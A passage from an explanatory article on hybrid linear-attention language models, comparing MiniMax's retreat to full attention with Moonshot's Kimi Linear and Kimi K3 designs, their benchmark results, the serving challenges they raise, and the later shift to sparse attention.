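FlashMorph's lead over one-at-a-time selection is small here, and its clearest advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. Li and colleagues give a lower figure for their own token use, 5 to 6 billion. FlashMorph was more dependable with other linear layers. At 1.7B, when the replacement was GLA or Lightning Attention, choosing layers one at a time did worse than even spacing, while FlashMorph did better.

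The 1.7B hybrids' apparent advantage in recall over the original comes entirely from SQuAD, where the FlashMorph hybrid scored 54.3% and the original 39.8%. The hybrid had extra training on long texts, which may explain the gain. It scored lower than the original on FDA (74.1% against 79.0%) and SWDE (82.2% against 85.1%). The losses are larger at 0.6B, and Li and colleagues also found that smaller models lost more. With a quarter of the layers left as full attention, their 1.5B Qwen2.5 hybrid scored 54 on RULER against the original's 87, while the 7B hybrid scored 86 against 94.

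Conversion can also let a model handle longer text. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* describes HypeNet, a hybrid with a new way of encoding positions, and reports converting the Qwen3 models to it using 2.3 billion tokens, with little loss of quality. Lan and colleagues tested a 1.7B hybrid with the same position encoding on single-needle retrieval, the easier kind of needle test. It found the needle in 128,000 tokens at least 94% of the time, while the original Qwen3 scored zero at that length.

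## What happened when hybrids were built at production scale?

Most of the controlled experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger, and their developers have to serve them cheaply to many users at once. Two Chinese companies that had built hybrids came to opposite conclusions in October 2025. MiniMax went back to full attention, while Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear, a hybrid that beat a matched full-attention model. Moonshot has since used the same design in its largest models.

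### Why MiniMax gave up its hybrid

MiniMax chose its first hybrid design by testing models with 1 billion parameters. The hybrids in *MiniMax-01* (2025) used full attention in every eighth layer. The remaining layers used either one of several kinds of linear layer or sliding-window attention with windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens. MiniMax left out wider windows because they trained more slowly than Lightning Attention, the linear layer it eventually chose.

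The full-size model, MiniMax-Text-01, has 456 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model that stores many alternative feed-forward blocks and runs only a few for each token, so about 46 billion parameters are active at a time. MiniMax then developed it into M1, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought and accepts a million tokens. Linear layers save the most computation on long outputs. MiniMax reported that generating 100,000 tokens with M1 took a quarter of the arithmetic needed by DeepSeek R1, which uses full attention, although the two models differ in more than their attention.

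The next model, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers and accepts at most 192,000 tokens, about a fifth of M1's limit. MiniMax explained why it chose full attention in a post shortly after the release. When it developed MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks then in use, including MMLU, LongBench and a set of maths problems, as had MiniMax's smaller hybrids. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must combine several facts to reach an answer.

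Allen-Zhu's two-hop test, on which every design below 8 billion parameters scored close to chance, suggests why small models gave no warning.

MiniMax developed a substitute test for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But it could not tell whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undetected weaknesses. Detecting a statistically clear difference on harder tasks also takes far more computing power. MiniMax added that architectures respond differently to different training data, so new data could reverse the result of an earlier comparison.

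The company gave no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so its size is hard to judge. The result also comes from an early type of linear layer. Lightning Attention uses RetNet's simple update, and RetNet hybrids did badly in Wang and colleagues' recall tests. If the full-size model kept the ratio used in the early tests, it had half as much full attention as a 3:1 hybrid.

Some readers took the post as proof that efficient attention had failed. Scholak, whose team builds hybrids, argued that MiniMax's reasons strengthened the case for them. MiniMax had not given up on efficient attention, and wrote that the benefits of linear and sparse attention would grow as texts became longer and GPU improvements slowed.

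### Sliding windows at full scale

MiniMax did publish numbers for another kind of hybrid, which combined full attention with sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the attempt to convert M2 to this design by continuing pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. MiniMax varied the share of full attention, the position encoding and the way it mixed the two kinds of attention, and also tried sink tokens. The table compares full attention with a window hybrid after pretraining.

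| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several needles requested, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles requested, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation from a language guide in the prompt (two directions) | 60.0, 44.8 | 45.0, 27.2 |

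The window hybrid matched full attention on general knowledge and maths but scored much lower on tasks that depend on a long prompt. MiniMax then fine-tuned both versions and compared them on 12 further tests. Full attention won seven, the hybrid won four, and they tied on one. On repairing real software, full attention scored 54.7 and the hybrid 50.2, but on a simulated retail help desk the hybrid led 67.5 to 62.3. Most of the hybrid's large losses were on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens.

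These results show at production scale that a model can lose long-range recall without scoring any lower on the usual benchmarks. They are not direct evidence about linear layers, because a sliding-window layer, unlike a linear one, has no state to carry older content forward.

MiniMax traced the failure to conversion. By its analysis, the heads that retrieve earlier text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. This matches the finding that hybrids converted with evenly spaced attention layers lose the retrieval heads in the layers that are replaced. MiniMax thought that leaving those heads unchanged would help, but that finding all of them by hand was nearly impossible.

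Xiaomi had better results with windows. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned sink bias, which lets the head attend to little or nothing when no token is relevant. MiniMax had tried sink tokens and concluded that sinks were not its problem. Both companies could be right if Xiaomi trained its models as hybrids from the start, which would have avoided the conversion problem.

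### Kimi Linear's matched comparison

Moonshot ran the largest published comparison of a linear hybrid and a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Zhang and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The first used MLA, the compressed form of full attention, in every layer. The second was a GDN hybrid, and the third was Kimi Linear, which has three KDA layers for every MLA layer. All three trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, first in passages of 4,096 tokens and then in longer ones.

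The table shows some results after pretraining. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The four tests from RULER to Frames use texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In MRCR, the model must return one particular earlier reply from a long conversation that contains similar ones, and the questions in Frames require facts from several articles.

| Test | Full attention | GDN hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
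| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

On 14 tests with short prompts, Kimi Linear beat full attention 13 times and tied once. That lead is unlikely to be luck, even though each design was trained only once. The GDN hybrid won eight of the 14 and lost six, roughly a draw. After fine-tuning, Kimi Linear beat full attention on 10 of 12 tests, including one of graduate-level science questions (62.1 against 57.1).

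The long-context result is less secure. Kimi Linear won five of the eight tests, but its average lead of 2.3 points depended on removing position information from its attention layers. A version that kept this information averaged 51.8, slightly below full attention. The hybrid can drop it because the KDA layers keep track of word order. That is a real advantage, but the resulting gain is not evidence that KDA itself recalls distant text well. Full attention also stayed ahead on Frames, the test closest to the multi-hop reasoning that troubled MiniMax, though by only 1.7 points.

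Zhang and colleagues also trained Kimi Linear and the full-attention model further on maths problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The algorithm and settings were the same for both. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster, and the gap widened as training went on. It also improved faster and further on two separate sets of maths problems. These results are encouraging because MiniMax's hybrid had run into trouble during reinforcement learning, but they cover only maths.

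The comparison seems fair to the baseline. In a separate experiment with five smaller model sizes, the team tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them unchanged for Kimi Linear. Kimi Linear still needed less computation to reach a given loss.

A more serious limitation is that Kimi Linear has about a fifteenth as many active parameters as MiniMax-Text-01. MiniMax's small hybrids had also matched full attention, and the deficit appeared only in a larger model, so the comparison does not show whether a KDA hybrid would have the same problem at MiniMax-Text-01's scale.

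### How much faster Kimi Linear runs

Linear layers save time only on long texts. MiniMax estimated that, in theory, linear attention requires less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which the advantage in throughput began at about 8,000 tokens. Kimi Linear processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as full attention, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. These figures are consistent with a model that still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, which limits the speedup in attention to at most fourfold.

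Generation sped up more. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per token, which Zhang and colleagues report is 6.3 times as fast as full attention. Having a quarter as many full-attention layers cannot explain the whole speedup. The researchers also credit the smaller cache, which leaves room to process more requests together.

### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters with Kimi K3. Of these, 104 billion are active per token, more than twice as many as are active in MiniMax-Text-01. SGLang lists 24 MLA layers alongside the 69 KDA layers, so K3's cache is about a quarter as large as it would be with MLA in all 93 layers.

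Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026) reports that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, which roughly means that it needs 40% as much computation for the same result. But KDA is only one of several changes that Moonshot credits for the gain, so its own contribution can't be determined from the total. K3 also chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token, and Moonshot improved the training data and procedure. Another new component, attention residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their running sum. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that this component lowered the validation loss slightly but consistently and added about 4% to the cost of training.

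In Moonshot's tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest proprietary models at the time, and beat the other models tested. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 with Moonshot's usual setup, which shortened the model's working history once it reached 300,000 tokens. It scored 90.4 when it kept the full history, up to a million tokens. The similar scores suggest that K3 still works well with very long histories, though some of the tasks may never have reached 300,000 tokens.

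K3's performance is good evidence that a 3:1 hybrid can come close to the best models, and that whatever held MiniMax back does not affect every hybrid of that size. It is much weaker evidence about the remaining quality gap, because a finished model's scores depend heavily on its data, size and later training, and there is no full-attention K3 to compare it with. Kimi Linear does have a matched full-attention baseline, but it is a small model.

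### Serving a memory that overwrites itself

A hybrid that matches full attention in quality can still cost more to run if the serving software cannot run it efficiently. In 2025, MiniMax named three unsolved problems: prefix caching, low-precision storage and speculative decoding. All three arise because a linear layer keeps overwriting a single state, whereas a KV cache adds an entry for each token. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), K3 breaks most of the assumptions built into serving software.

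Prefix caching saves work when requests begin with the same text. A coding assistant, for example, sends the whole conversation again at every step. If 50,000 tokens are old and 500 are new, a server that has kept the KV cache needs to process only the 500. If the user edits a message at token 40,000, the server can still reuse the entries before that point. A linear layer's state after 50,000 tokens mixes all of them together, so the server cannot recover the state at token 40,000 from it.

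The solution is to save copies of the state along the way. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how this widely used serving software stores snapshots of the KDA state and matches new requests against them. It copies a snapshot before adding new tokens, so the original remains available for other requests. The extra memory can be modest. For the linear model with the shape of Llama 3 8B, one snapshot would take 34 MB, as much as the KV cache for 256 tokens. A snapshot every 4,096 tokens would add a sixteenth of the memory a full-attention model's cache needs for the same text.

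K3's prices show how much prefix caching matters. When K3 was released, Moonshot charged $3.00 per million input tokens but only $0.30 per million for cached ones, and it reported that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work came from the cache. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million. A hybrid without prefix caching would have lost most of that discount, and the loss could easily outweigh the savings from its linear layers.

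Low precision is the second problem. Software saves time and memory by storing numbers in 16 bits or fewer, which rounds them slightly. MiniMax found linear attention far more sensitive to this rounding than full attention. This is plausibly because a linear layer computes each state from the previous one, so a rounding error can persist and affect later updates, whereas the entries in full attention's KV cache don't change once computed.

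MiniMax had serious precision problems while training M1 with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, one program generates answers and another recomputes the probability of each token to adjust the model. If the two programs round numbers differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also warn that this mismatch can make training unstable, and they limited its effect by changing how the algorithm weights the generated answers.

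Moonshot changed KDA for K3. To process many tokens in parallel, the software divides by accumulated decay factors. If a channel forgets almost everything within a few tokens, the divisor becomes so small that the result no longer fits in a 16-bit number. Kimi Linear's software avoided this with a slower calculation inside each group of 16 tokens. K3 instead limits how much a channel can shrink to a factor of e⁵, or about 148, per token, according to a newsletter summary of its technical report. Over 16 tokens the largest possible factor is e⁸⁰, about 5 × 10³⁴. K3's 16-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so the fast calculation works for every token. Such a limit need not hurt quality, since the KDA variant with a bounded gate was among the best in the small comparison by Siems and colleagues.

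The third problem is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts the first two. With a KV cache, the software deletes the last two entries and continues. A linear layer's state already includes the rejected tokens, so the software has to either restore a copy from before the draft and process the two accepted tokens again, or save the state after every drafted token. K3 uses a draft model, so hybrids can still use the technique.

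In 2025, MiniMax called all three problems solvable. By July 2026, open software could serve K3 with prefix caching, and vLLM's developers wrote that other hybrids of the same type would benefit from their work. Developers of future hybrids should therefore face less of this difficulty than MiniMax did.

### What other developers chose

Several other large developers use hybrids, with different layers for different purposes. The table lists some of these hybrids alongside models that use full or sparse attention throughout. In sparse attention, each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

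| Models | Developer | Cheaper layers | Layers that can reach any earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | Mamba | Full attention in one layer out of eight |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute | Mamba-2, in parallel with attention | Full attention in every block |
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | GDN | Full attention |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 | Full attention |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | KDA | Full attention |
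| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | KDA | Sparse attention |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Sliding windows | Full attention |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 | DeepSeek, Z.ai | None | Sparse attention |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | MiniMax | None | Full attention |

All of these models keep some layers that can look up any earlier token, which fits the evidence that pure linear models are weakest at recall. Their linear layers vary much more, though two developers besides Moonshot have settled on GDN or KDA.

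Adoption is limited evidence of quality. A company may accept a small loss in quality for a large saving in cost, and can often hide the loss with better data or more training. Developers also copy one another's published designs and reuse open software, so five hybrids are not five independent tests. MiniMax shipped two hybrids before concluding that the design had a serious weakness.

### Sparse attention as a rival and a partner

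MiniMax kept full attention for the rest of the M2 series, and SemiAnalysis notes its use in M2.7. For the next generation, the company chose sparse attention rather than returning to linear layers. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that it switched because hardware could not keep up with the quadratic scaling of full attention.

Sparse attention had become a serious alternative by then. Chen Zhang's history, *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (2026), dates its arrival as a basic building block to 2025, when DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference. DeepSeek's later version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), adds a small learned indexer that scores the earlier tokens for each query. The layer then applies softmax attention only to the highest-scoring tokens.

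The method avoids the central weakness of a linear layer because it chooses which tokens matter only after the query arrives. Each token keeps its own entry in the cache, so the model can access any selected token exactly. However, the indexer can miss the right token, and it must still score every earlier one, though with much less arithmetic than attention uses. The cache still grows with the text, because a later query may need any earlier token.

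Linear layers therefore remove most of the cache, while sparse attention removes most of the remaining computation. Moonshot combined them in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The model keeps all 69 of K3's KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DSA, which selects at most 2,048 positions per query. For a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of what each full-attention layer would process. According to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), the aim was to reduce the cost of long texts.

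Moonshot AI converted K3 to sparse attention without pretraining a new model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more compute spent on post-training. The conversion probably worked better than MiniMax's sliding windows because sparse attention can still reach distant tokens, so existing retrieval heads can still work.

K3.1 Pro is clearly stronger than K3, scoring 61.2% to K3's 55.95% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests realistic work in a computer terminal, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Because the attention layers and the amount of training changed together, these gains do not show how sparse attention affected quality. At most, they make a severe loss of quality unlikely.

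The price also fell, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about a third less than K3's, according to 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). More efficient attention would allow such a cut, but competition from much cheaper Chinese models could also explain it. The cache should be no smaller than K3's, since the 24 sparse layers still store an entry for every token.
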